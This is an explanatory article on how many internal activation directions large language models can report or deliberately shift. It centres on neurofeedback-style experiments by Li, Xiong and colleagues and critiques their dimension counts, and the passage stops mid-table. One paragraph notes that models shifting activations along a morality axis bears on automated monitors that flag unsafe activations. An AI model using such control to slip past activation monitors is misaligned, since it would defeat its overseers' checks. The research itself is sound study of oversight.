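# Metacognitive dimensionality in large language models: how many of its own internal directions a model can monitor

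## What it means to count the directions a model can monitor

Metacognitive dimensionality is the number of independent directions in a language model's internal activity that the model can report on or control. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, each vector has 4,096 entries and so can vary in 4,096 independent ways. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read all of these numbers. The model itself answers only in text, and it is not obvious how much of the information in its activations it can report.

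In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "metacognitive space" for the directions a model can report or control. They concluded that this space has far fewer dimensions than the space of activations. The meaning of that claim depends on how "dimension" is defined, and researchers use the word for at least five different quantities.

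### Activations, directions and projections

Llama and its relatives are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Roughly, for one token at layer l:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention uses the vectors of earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network) works on the token's own vector. Layers add to the residual stream, so its width never changes, and an axis found at layer 5 still exists at layer 25. "Activation" here means the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer.

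A direction, or axis, is a vector of length one in this space. An activation's projection on an axis is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a toy space of three numbers, the activation (2, 1, 2) has a projection of 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2.0 on the axis (0.6, 0.8, 0). The same activation has a projection of −1.0 on the axis (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which is at right angles to the first. The very different activation (2, 1, −5) also has a projection of 2.0 on the first axis, because a projection keeps one number and discards everything at right angles to the axis. Fully describing the toy activation takes three projections, and fully describing a Llama-3.1-8B activation takes 4,096.

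Principal component analysis finds the axis along which the activations vary most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along three components are 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the first component explains 90% of the variance and the last explains 1%. High-variance components are called "early". The sample size limits how many components the analysis can find. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) gives a case where 64 examples of a 768-entry activation yield at most 63 components with any variance. Li and colleagues fitted their axes to 600 sentences, with one averaged activation per sentence, so at most 599 components could show variance. Their analysis could not have ranked the other 3,497 directions.

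A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations, such as whether a sentence describes a moral or an immoral act. Logistic regression, the usual choice, projects the activation onto a single axis and compares the result with a threshold. This axis has a meaning by construction, whereas a principal component need not have one. Most of the components that Li and colleagues computed overlapped little or not at all with their morality axis.

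The experiments also rely on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. To measure whether an instruction shifts a projection, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of measurements in the two conditions, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. If projections average 1.5 under the prompt for high values and 0.5 under the prompt for low ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 2, then d = 0.5.

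### Five quantities that share a name

1. Width: the number of entries in the activation vector. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096 at every layer, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note. Neuroscientists call the equivalent quantity for a brain recording its ambient dimension.
2. Occupied dimension: the number of dimensions that the activations actually spread over when the model processes text.
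3. Decodable dimension: the number of directions whose projections an outside probe can read.
4. Reportable dimension: the number of directions whose projections the model can state correctly.
5. Controllable dimension: the number of directions along which the model can shift its activations when a prompt asks it to.

Activations can occupy fewer dimensions than the vector has entries, because ordinary text doesn't necessarily move the vector in every possible direction. A probe can't decode anything from a direction along which activations don't vary, so the number of decodable dimensions can't exceed the number of occupied ones. In principle the two numbers are close, because a projection is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and a linear probe with enough examples from the same layer could recover any such sum. Decoding recovers less when there are too few examples, when the probe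 reads a different layer from the one in question, or when the target is a property such as morality that may not lie along a single direction.

The step from decodable to reportable is much larger. A probe works on the activation directly, but for the model to report a projection, its later layers have to detect it, connect it with the question and produce the right word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but does not show whether later layers use it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) similarly argue in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* that although an experimenter may find a variable in brain activity with a linear decoder, there is no prior reason to think that the brain relies on that decoder.

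In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) pushed the final-layer activation of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by the same small amount along different axes and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. The average change was 6.0 nats along the eight axes that matter most to the output, 0.56 along eight random axes, and only 0.12 along the eight axes with the most variance (a nat is a unit for the difference between two probability distributions). A probe would easily read the projections onto those high-variance axes, even though changing them barely affects what the model writes next. The test concerns next-word prediction at one layer of a small model, so it bears on self-report only by analogy.

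Reporting carries information from the activation to the output, whereas control carries it from the instruction to the activation and must change the activation along the right axis. At an early layer, the model has done little processing of the instruction but has many layers left to read the result, while near the last layer it has processed the instruction more but has few layers left. A model may therefore be able to report on an axis that it cannot control.

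An instruction to write cheerfully will also shift a model's activations along every direction that correlates with cheerful text, including directions the model could not report if asked. Control comes last in the list because deliberately shifting a single direction is plausibly harder than reading it, but the controllable directions are not guaranteed to be a subset of the reportable ones.

### How many dimensions the activations occupy

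Published figures for the occupied dimension range from about ten to nearly four thousand for models of the same width, 4,096. Most of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what to count. Jazayeri and Ostojic use the example of points on a ring. One number, the angle, locates any point, so the ring's intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring needs two linear axes and a warped one needs three or more. This number of axes is the ring's embedding dimension. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes a case in rats where the activity of more than a hundred grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position, lay on a two-dimensional surface that needed about six linear dimensions to contain it.

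Most counts of linear dimensions in language models are high. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed their effective rank. This is calculated by rescaling the singular values of the data (the spread along each principal axis) to sum to one, then taking the exponential of their entropy. The result ranges from 1, when all the spread is along a single axis, to 4,096, when it is equal along all 4,096 axes. The residual stream's effective rank was around 90% of its full width. When the researchers deleted all components and restored them from largest to smallest, they needed 96.9% of them, about 3,970, to recover 99% of the model's lost performance.

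Other figures look far lower. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components hold 40–90% of the variance in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible, since a few axes can hold most of the variance while thousands share the rest. The share held by the top few also depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components reach 50–90% of the variance at some depths in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, whereas Llama-3-8B needs hundreds. It traces the most extreme cases to a handful of very large activation values.

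Low-variance directions still matter to the computation. In Quemy's measurements, two directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer, but keeping prediction error (perplexity) within 5% of normal required 70–90% of the dimensions in each of six models. The number of coordinates needed also depended on what was being estimated. Six were enough for a fairly good estimate of GPT-2 small's uncertainty about its next word, but estimating its full set of next-word probabilities required hundreds.

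Estimates of intrinsic dimension come out near ten. The standard estimators compare distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours grows as the d-th power of the distance, so a neighbourhood with twice as many points is 2^(1/d) times as wide. That is 2 times as wide on a line, 1.41 times on a plane and 1.07 times in ten dimensions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to five models of width 4,096, including Llama-3-8B. It found values on the order of ten, with a peak that came fairly early in the layers of most of the models. On shuffled text, the peak largely disappeared. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models between 768 and 4,096 wide.

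These low estimates may be unreliable. Schulte and Rügamer prove that no layer of a typical network can raise the intrinsic dimension of its input, because each layer stretches distances by at most a bounded factor. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. In a language model, the true dimension is zero under the formal definitions, because a finite vocabulary yields only a countable set of possible activations, and a countable set has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions.

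The estimated dimension also depends on which words are sampled and how many examples there are of each. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but that the order reversed once both classes had the same number of distinct words and of examples per word. The estimator measures differences between words if the sample has fewer examples of each word than the estimator's neighbourhood has points, and measures how one word varies with context if it has more.

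For self-report, the number of directions a model can report should be compared with the linear dimension of its activations, because a direction is itself a linear object. A model whose activations lay on a flat ring could report two directions, although the ring's intrinsic dimension is one. Similarly, a model whose activations have an intrinsic dimension of ten could report more than ten directions. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* shows that for several standard models of how neurons encode variables, linear dimension grows at least exponentially with intrinsic dimension.

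### Lists of directions, and reports at the same time

Even if tests show that a model can report 50 perpendicular directions, it may not have a 50-dimensional reportable space, because a linear space contains every mixture of its axes and the tests have not covered the mixtures. Suppose a model can tell whether the projection on each of two axes is above or below zero. If the projections are 3 and −1 for one sentence and 1 and −3 for another, the model answers "above" and "below" both times. But on the axis halfway between the two, the first sentence projects to 1.41 and the second to −1.41, so correct answers on the original axes do not determine the answer on the one between them. Li and colleagues write only that the reportable axes "approximately span" a space.

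The choice of axes can also distort the count. Suppose a model can report exactly one direction, an equal mixture of 100 principal components, so that its cosine with each component is 0.1. If the projections onto the components are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the model's reports about that direction will match the correct label for any single component 53% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.1)/π), against 50% by chance. With enough trials, all 100 components would count as reportable under a test of statistical significance, and none would under a test that required 60% accuracy, although the true number is one.

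Even a sound count covers what the model can report across many separate prompts, and the number of directions it can report at once may be far smaller. For example, a model might be able to report any one of 1,000 axes, depending on the prompt, but only one at a time. Li and colleagues compare monitoring to a searchlight that can turn towards different objects in a dark room. Every prompt in their experiments targets a single axis, and they leave tasks with more target axes to future work, so their results concern how many axes a model can report across prompts and don't measure how many it can report at once.

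*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gives a figure closer to simultaneous capacity, though for information in general and not for self-report. It multiplies together the Jacobians of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. The product has an effective rank of 6.7, so the preprint concludes that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the final layer, and that this caps the number of independent features one pass through the network can carry.

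"Caps" seems too strong, because effective rank discounts weak directions without excluding them. The formula used here also squares the singular values, which gives a lower result than Wang and colleagues' version would. In addition, a Jacobian describes small changes around a particular input. Quemy found that each position in a text has its own Jacobian, and that averaging them blurs the differences between directions. If the seven directions change from one input to the next, the total across inputs could be large.

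### First-order and second-order processing

Psychologists describe metacognition as "cognition about cognitive phenomena", a phrase quoted in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*. First-order processing does a task, such as recalling a name or adding 36 and 59. Second-order processing monitors or regulates first-order processing, such as by sensing that the recalled name is wrong or explaining which intermediate sums led to 95. Performance at the two levels can differ, so a person may do well on a memory test but be poor at judging which answers were right. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a common division of metacognition into monitoring and control processes, which correspond to report and control in the list above.

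Laboratory studies usually measure metacognition through confidence. A person answers a series of questions and rates their confidence in each answer, and the researcher checks whether confidence is higher when the answer is correct. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are vulnerable to response biases, such as a habit of rating everything highly, and they review alternatives based on signal detection theory.

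Some psychologists reserve "metacognition" for cases that involve a conscious representation of the process being monitored. Li and colleagues drop that condition and state that their use of the word implies neither consciousness nor human-like mechanisms in a language model. They also move away from confidence ratings because, they argue, a verbal rating alone makes it hard to separate the computation that does a task from any computation that monitors it. They instead use the projection of the model's activations on a chosen axis, a first-order quantity that the researcher can compute. The researcher converts this value into a label and compares the model's answer with it.

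## Predicting labels computed from the model's own activations

In neurofeedback, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. In a typical experiment on fear, the subject looks at pictures of spiders while a computer turns their brain activity into a single fear score. The subject tries to lower the score by any mental strategy that works, such as imagining lovely spiders. Li and colleagues adapted this technique to language models. In their reporting task, the model sees sentences paired with scores computed from its own activations, and then has to give the score of a new sentence. Unlike the subject in neurofeedback, the model does not try to change the score.

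### How the reporting task works

Li and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a public dataset on moral judgment. Each sentence describes, in the first person, a morally acceptable or unacceptable act or intention. They used 600 sentences to find the axes and the other 600 for the task, so no sentence in a prompt had helped define the axis being tested.

To label sentence i, they averaged its activations at one layer over all T of its tokens, projected the average on an axis w and compared the result with a threshold θ:

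h̄ᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ hᵢ,ₜ

aᵢ = w · h̄ᵢ

yᵢ = 1 if aᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold is the median projection on that axis, so half of the sentences get each label. If four sentences have projections of 3.1, 0.4, −0.2 and −2.5, the median is 0.1 and the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The label discards the distance from the median, so 0.4 and −0.2 get different labels even though they are close. A model that tracks the axis only roughly will therefore make most of its mistakes on sentences near the median. Li and colleagues also tried eight levels instead of two and show similar results for control.

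The prompt is a chat that opens with an instruction describing a classification task and explaining the score as "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". In every turn the user writes "Say something", and the assistant replies with a sentence from the dataset followed by its score. The request is deliberately neutral because a request for something immoral would reveal the axis. Up to 256 of these examples precede a new sentence whose score is missing. The researchers supply the whole conversation, including the assistant's sentences, as one text and check whether the model gives more probability to 0 or to 1 as the missing score.

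All the labels in a prompt come from one axis at one layer, and the prompt does not describe that axis. The model has to work out from the examples which of several thousand directions the labels follow, and also detect where the new sentence falls along that direction. A wrong answer can come from a failure at either step.

The study covers seven chat-tuned models, four of them Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three of them smaller Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba. The main reporting results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the study breaks results down by layer for that model and Qwen2.5-7B. For the control experiments, which share the labelled examples, Li and colleagues list five layers per model (at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth) and example counts that double from 2 to 256, plus a run with no examples.

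For some of these layers, the model cannot answer correctly by reading the activation directly. The label depends on the vectors of all the sentence's tokens, and the model answers at a later token, so attention has to carry the information there. Attention at each layer reads the earlier tokens' vectors as output by the previous layer. No layer follows the last one, so the model cannot read the last layer's vectors for the sentence from the answer position. If it correctly predicts labels computed from those vectors, it must be using related information from earlier layers.

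### A morality axis and seven axes ranked by variance

One target is the morality axis, which Li and colleagues fitted by logistic regression separately at each layer. Each sentence is labeled by its projection onto this axis, so its label can differ from the human judgment in the dataset. This axis tests whether a model reports a direction more easily when it represents something a person could name.

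The other targets are principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the same layer. They test whether the amount of variance along a direction matters. Component 512 is close to the end of the 599 available, and the order of components that far down depends partly on which sentences were in the sample.

The design tests the effect of variance better than the effect of meaning. It has seven components to compare but only one meaningful axis per layer. That axis also differs from the components in its share of the variance, and the prompts make morality salient because the dataset consists entirely of moral scenarios. A stronger test of meaning would use several interpretable axes and pair each with an uninterpretable one of the same variance.

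### What the model learned to report

Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It rose fastest for the morality axis, where it soon plateaued above the accuracy for any component. Accuracy was higher for the early components than for the late ones, although Li and colleagues describe performance on the components overall as "substantial". Accuracy also varied between layers in a way that overlap with the morality axis did not explain. The preprint plots these results but does not tabulate them, so the order of the axes can be read more reliably than the size of the gaps between them.

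A larger study by an overlapping team found the same ordering. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of axis with eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt held a sequence of 500 labelled sentences, and they recorded the model's prediction at successive points in the sequence. They ran 100 sequences for each combination of layer and axis, then reran each with the labels 0 and 1 swapped to cancel out any general preference for one answer. Accuracy was much higher and improved faster for the morality axis and components 1, 2, 4 and 8 than for components 32, 128 and 512. Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern on five datasets, which included sentiment, grammar and political claims.

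In this version, the researchers computed every sentence's label before assembling the prompts. Each label therefore describes the activation the sentence produced earlier, while the activation during the task also reflects hundreds of preceding examples. The two are presumably similar, but strictly speaking the model is predicting how it responded to the sentence in a different context.

To judge how much the models could improve, Li and colleagues compared them with an "ideal observer", a logistic regression with full access to the activations, which predicted the labels much more accurately. They concluded that the information along each axis is accessible in principle but that a model can report only some of it. The preprint's abstract says that models can monitor "only a subset of their neural mechanisms". The proceedings version changes this to "only a small subset of their neural activations",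 which is closer to what the task measures, since a principal component need not correspond to any mechanism.

The reporting task doesn't produce a count of dimensions, because Li and colleagues didn't set an accuracy threshold for counting an axis as reportable. Their estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions comes from the control experiments.

The results also leave open how the model arrives at its answers. Li and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those already seen in ordinary in-context learning. The labels may be partly predictable from the wording of the sentences, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier positive results on control do not rule out "superficial mechanisms". *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to address this kind of question by adapting the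 reporting task to Gemma and Llama models, which were given a question and had to predict their own "belief dominance", a measure of their internal beliefs. The researchers then altered the models' internal state and found a causal link between that state and the report. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a guess based on the wording also passes through the activations, so altering them could change that guess too.

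### Slow learning with full access

The inference from low accuracy to lack of access is the weakest part of the argument. The label is a fixed function of the activation, so an observer who saw the activation and knew the axis and threshold would always be right, on component 512 as well as component 1. An observer who has to learn the axis from examples will make mistakes, and how many depends on the number of examples. Li and colleagues do not state in the preprint how many labelled sentences they used to train the ideal observer. If they used more than the model had in its prompt, some of the accuracy gap between the observer and the model is due to the amount of training rather than to access.

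Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule to limited data, shows how large this effect could be. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. With labels coded as +1 and −1, ridge regression finds the weights b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b · xᵢ)² + α|b|²

where xᵢ is the activation for example i and α is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Along a principal component with variance λ, the squared projections of N examples add up to about Nλ. The ridge solution divides by Nλ + α where an unpenalised fit would divide by Nλ, so it recovers about

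λ / (λ + α/N)

of the weight. With α = 10 and N = 256, the recovered share is 0.99 for a component with variance 4 and 0.09 for one with variance 0.004. The learner sees every entry of every activation in both cases.

A ridge learner's mistakes on a low-variance axis come from the other directions. Among 256 sentences, the labels will by chance correlate slightly with some high-variance directions, so the learner gives those directions some weight, and their contribution outweighs the small one from the correct axis. The shrunken weight on the correct axis doesn't cause mistakes on its own, because the predicted label depends only on the sign of the result. Suppose that activations are normally distributed and vary independently along 21 directions, 20 with variance 4 and one with variance 0.004. With 256 examples, a ridge learner would predict labels based on one of the high-variance directions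 with about 93% accuracy, but would reach only about 58% on the low-variance one. With 2,560 examples, accuracy on the low-variance direction would rise to about 95%.

The illustration reproduces the main finding, that models report early components better than late ones, in a learner with no limit on access. Real activations have thousands of directions, which should make a low-variance one even harder to find. The ordering of the components alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model cannot detect a direction or has not yet identified it. The illustration doesn't show that slow learning explains the results, since the true variances and the model's effective penalty could be quite different.

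### Simple learners given the same examples

A fair comparison would give a simple learner the same examples as the model. Xiong and colleagues came close by testing six learners on the model's final-layer activations. One, a prototype learner, averages the activations of all examples with each label and assigns a new sentence to whichever average is nearer. Others store every example, copy the label of the most similar one, or adjust a linear rule after each example. The Kalman filter is of this last kind, and here it amounts to ridge regression updated one example at a time. Xiong and colleagues tried settings that correspond to ridge penalties between 0.1 and 10, and the illustration above uses the strongest.

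The prototype learner matched the language models' answers best. Xiong and colleagues report that more flexible linear learners, using the same activations, can get more labels right than the language model. If so, a lack of examples cannot explain the model's whole shortfall, because the better learners had no more examples than it did.

This still doesn't show that the model lacks access, because it may simply learn inefficiently. A prototype learner is especially poor at picking up faint directions. For a label based on a component with variance λ, and under the same assumptions as in the illustration, its accuracy is about

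1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ² = λ² / (λ² + (π/2) S/N)

and S is the sum of the squared variances of all the other directions. Since the variances enter as squares, a component with a thousandth of the variance needs about a million times as many examples. The table compares the two learners in the made-up case with 21 directions.

| Learner | Variance 4, 256 examples | Variance 0.004, 256 examples | Variance 0.004, 2,560 examples |
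|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 93% | 58% | 95% |
| Prototype | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The prototype learner would need about 31 million examples to reach 75% on the small direction. A language model that learned this way would appear unable to detect late components at any realistic prompt length, even if every layer could read them perfectly.

The same rule could account for the early plateau on the morality axis, where more examples no longer help. The difference between the two class averages leans towards high-variance directions, and it lines up with the true axis only if that axis is a principal component. If the true axis is an equal mixture of one component with variance 4 and another with variance 1, a prototype learner levels off at about 89% however many examples it gets. The morality axis is not in general a principal component, so a plateau below the ideal observer's accuracy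 is compatible with full access here too.

Xiong and colleagues put more weight on the geometry of the activations than on the number of examples. They grouped the sentences' final-layer activations by label and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the two groups. For the morality axis and the early components, the groups became easier to separate as the number of examples grew, but for the late components they stayed mixed even after hundreds of examples. Across models, axes, layers and numbers of examples, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with this measure of separability and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions over which each group spread. The correlations were weaker for Qwen3 4B on the five datasets, at 0.52 and −0.58. They infer that failure can reflect a mismatch between the task and the structure the model acquired in pretraining, rather than too few examples.

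That may be right, but the correlations don't establish it. A model that has not yet identified which axis the labels follow would not be expected to separate the two groups, so the groups would stay mixed under either explanation. A few hundred examples is also a small number by the standard of the ridge illustration. Xiong and colleagues allow that the limits may lie partly in the model's learning rule.

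### A baseline that would separate the explanations

The comparison with simple learners is incomplete as evidence about access. The learners read the final layer, whereas the labels come from five layers, and the final-layer activations already reflect whatever the model has learned from the earlier examples. Xiong and colleagues also do not report the learners' accuracy on each axis. The finding that some learners beat the model would mean much more if it held for component 512 than if it came mostly from the early components.

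A sharper baseline would train several linear learners on activations from the layer that defines the labels, using the same N sentences the model gets, and compare them with the model separately for each axis and each value of N. If the learners also scored near 50% on component 512 with 256 examples, the model's failure there would be no evidence about access. If they scored 90% and the model scored 55%, the shortfall would need explaining, though it could still come from the way the model learns. Comparing the model with a prototype learner at the same layer would help test that explanation, because accuracy well below even this crude rule would be hard to attribute to the way the model learns.

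Li and colleagues' comparison with neuroscience gives some reason to take slow learning seriously. People and animals also find it easier to learn neurofeedback signals that follow the natural patterns of their brain activity, yet with practice they can control single neurons. Those experiments usually take hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, while the language models had fixed weights and learned only from the examples in their prompts. The analogy is loose because the animals learned to control a signal rather than report it. Li and colleagues point out that a model could also learn a neurofeedback task through changes to its weights, and prompt length would then no longer limit the number of examples.

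## Shifting activations on request, and the estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can change its score, as a person does in neurofeedback. Their control tasks begin with the same kind of labelled sentences as the reporting task but end with an instruction to imitate one of the two labels.

### Free sentences and fixed sentences

The prompt describes a classification task followed by an imitation task, then gives the labelled sentences. In the last turn, the user tells the model to "imitate the behavior of label" 0 or 1 without copying any of the examples. As in the reporting task, the model has to infer the axis from the examples.

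In explicit control, the model writes a new sentence, and the researchers compute its projection on the target axis as they did for the labels. In implicit control, they draw a sentence at random from the dataset and place it in the conversation as if the model had written it.

Suppose the target is the morality axis and label 1 marks morally acceptable sentences. In the explicit task, a model trying to match label 1 might write about returning a lost wallet, and those words would raise the projection no matter who wrote them. In the implicit task, the sentence might describe cheating on an exam, whichever label the user asks for. If the projection still depends on the label, the instruction must have changed how the model processes the same kind of text. Attention makes this possible by letting the sentence's tokens draw on the vectors of the instruction before them.

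The digits 0 and 1 could also affect the activations directly, so the researchers swapped the labels in half of the conditions to cancel this out. "Imitate label 1" therefore sometimes meant the group with high projections and sometimes the group with low ones. They ran each combination of layer, axis and number of examples 100 times.

An implicit effect is better evidence of internal control than an explicit one, but it doesn't show that the regulation is deliberate. A language model's activations at each token partly encode its prediction of the next token, and an instruction to imitate the immoral sentences presumably makes immoral words more likely. That change could shift the projection on the morality axis as a side effect.

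### Reading the effect sizes

The effect of a prompt is measured as Cohen's d between the projections under the two instructions. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, d = 0.2 means that a run prompted for high values has a larger projection than one prompted for low values 56% of the time. This rises to 71% for d = 0.8 and 92% for d = 2.

Li and colleagues compute the standard error of d as

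SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

and draw 95% confidence intervals at d ± 1.96 × SE. With 100 runs under each instruction and a d close to zero, the standard error is about 0.14, so an effect smaller than about 0.28 would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

d is an imperfect way to compare the two tasks because it divides the shift by the spread. Random sentences from the dataset range from kind to cruel, so their projections vary a lot. The sentences a model writes to match one label may be more alike. If an instruction moved the average projection by 1 in both tasks, and the standard deviation was 1 for the written sentences and 2 for the random ones, d would be 1 in the explicit task and 0.5 in the implicit task. A paired design would remove the variation between sentences by running each dataset sentence under both instructions and comparing the two projections.

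### Larger effects in later layers and larger models

The most detailed results are for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, halfway through the model. In the explicit task, the effect on the target axis grew with the number of examples. It was largest for the morality axis, and significantly larger for early components such as component 2 than for late ones such as component 512. Variance doesn't fully explain this order, since ranking component 1, component 2 and the morality axis by variance gives a different order.

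The implicit task gave a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and came close to zero in the early layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the early layers may fail to interpret the instruction or to act on it. This is unsurprising given the architecture, because the labels change meaning between runs and the model needs several layers of attention to work out from the examples what the digit in the instruction means. The explicit task avoids this limit because each word the model writes re-enters at the first layer as input, so early layers can show a shift that later layers produced by choosing the words.

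Across all seven models, effects on the morality axis were consistently larger in the explicit task than in the implicit one, and they generally increased with depth and model size. Llama 3 models showed larger effects than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size at the same relative depth. Effects may increase with model size because larger models control their activations better, or just because they infer what the labels mean more quickly.

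The researchers also measured the projection on the same axis at every layer to see where the effect builds up. The effect grew gradually up to the layer where they had fitted the axis and then levelled off, except for the layer-1 axis in the implicit task. The gradual rise suggests that many layers contribute to the shift. For axes from intermediate layers, the effect fell sharply at the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret this fall as the last layer actively erasing the signal, but d would also fall if the last layer preserved the shift and added unrelated variation along the same axis.

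In the explicit task, where the model chose its own words, Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push the projection on the morality axis beyond its usual range when uncontrolled. The prompt did not ask for extreme values. The sentences in the dataset are short descriptions of everyday conduct, and a capable model could presumably write something more emphatically moral or immoral than any of them. The result therefore shows that the model can write text with an extreme projection, but not that it can produce one independently of the text. Li and colleagues are interested in the morality axis partly because an automated monitor could use a similar axis to flag unsafe activations. They say the broader effectiveness of their prompts against such monitors still needs systematic evaluation.

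All of these effects involve targets that someone reading the prompt might be able to infer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports no reliable control over targets that can't be inferred from the prompt.

### Where the figure comes from

A prompt aimed at one axis usually shifts others as well. To measure how selective the shift is, Li and colleagues define control precision. Write d(g, k) for the effect on component k of a prompt aimed at component g. Then

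precision(g) = |d(g, g)| / [(1/K) Σₖ |d(g, k)|]

where K is the number of components in the average. If a prompt has an effect of 0.6 on its target and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on three other components, the average is 0.25 and the precision is 2.4. A precision above 1 means that the prompt moves its target more than it moves the average component.

In the explicit task, average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. Li and colleagues concluded that the "metacognitively controllable space" has between 32 and 128 dimensions. This estimate applies only to control, not to reporting. They found the same pattern in the 70B model and in the implicit task, although precision was consistently lower in the latter.

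The main text defines precision slightly differently from the appendix, because it leaves the target out of the average. This changes the size of the ratio but not whether it is above or below 1, since a target that exceeds the average of the other components also exceeds the average of all of them.

The choice of components to average over could matter much more. The formula in the appendix sums from component 1 to component 512 without defining K, but only seven components served as targets. Suppose a prompt aimed at component 32 has an effect of 0.8 on each of components 1 to 8, 0.3 on components 9 to 64, and 0.1 on the rest. The average over the seven tested components is 0.53, so component 32 has a precision of 0.57 and fails. The average over all 512 components is 0.13, so component 32 has a precision of about 2.3 and passes easily. Including all the late components, most of which barely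 move, lowers the average and makes the test easier to pass.

### Seven components and one kind of sentence

Of the seven tested components, five passed (1, 2, 4, 8 and 32) and two failed (128 and 512). The estimate assumes that the 27 untested components among the first 32 would also pass, and that precision falls below 1 somewhere among the 95 untested components between 32 and 128. These assumptions would be reasonable if control declined steadily as variance declined, but Li and colleagues found that variance was not the only influence on control.

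The range is also wide. True figures of 35 for the 8B model and 120 for the 70B model would both fall within it, so the agreement between the two models doesn't show that the number of controllable dimensions stays constant as models grow.

A larger problem is that 600 sentences can reveal at most 599 components, which leaves most of the activation space untested. Some of the untested directions may be easy to control. For example, the sentences are all in English, so their activations would hardly vary along a direction that separates English from French, and that direction would not appear among the early components. But a model can switch to French when asked, which would shift its activations far along that direction. In this respect the estimate could be far too low.

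The sentences are also all about morality. Computer code or medical records would yield different components, and component 32 of one sample need not resemble component 32 of another. More accurately, the estimate is the approximate point at which selective control fails among the principal components of short moral scenarios, under prompts with 256 examples or fewer.

### A threshold that chance would meet on average

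Li and colleagues describe the threshold of 1 as an operational choice. It is a natural one, but a model with no control would also have an average precision of 1. Dividing a prompt's effect on each component by its average effect across components gives ratios that average exactly 1. If the prompts did nothing, every measured effect would be noise, and the target's ratio would on average be the same as any other component's, also 1. Without a significance test, a precision slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of control.

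The published pattern is unlikely to be noise, since it appears in two models and two tasks. Passing the threshold is still hard to interpret, because precision measures how selective an effect is, not how strong. An effect of 0.05 passes if the average is 0.02, while an effect of 0.9 fails if the average is 1. The formula also uses absolute values, so a prompt that asks for high projections but reliably lowers them would have the same precision as one that raises them by the same amount, although the signed values of d would reveal the mistake.

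A different criterion could change the count. Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues treat a significantly positive d as successful control. Some late components could meet that standard even though their precision is below 1, because a small effect can still be statistically significant.

### One shift that passes on two axes

Precision can also exceed 1 on more axes than the model controls. Suppose a model responds to every control prompt with the same shift, such as writing more emphatically, whichever axis the prompt targets. Suppose also that this shift has effects of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 on four axes, an average of 0.4.

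| Prompt aimed at | Effect on axis 1 | Effect on axis 2 | Effect on axis 3 | Effect on axis 4 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
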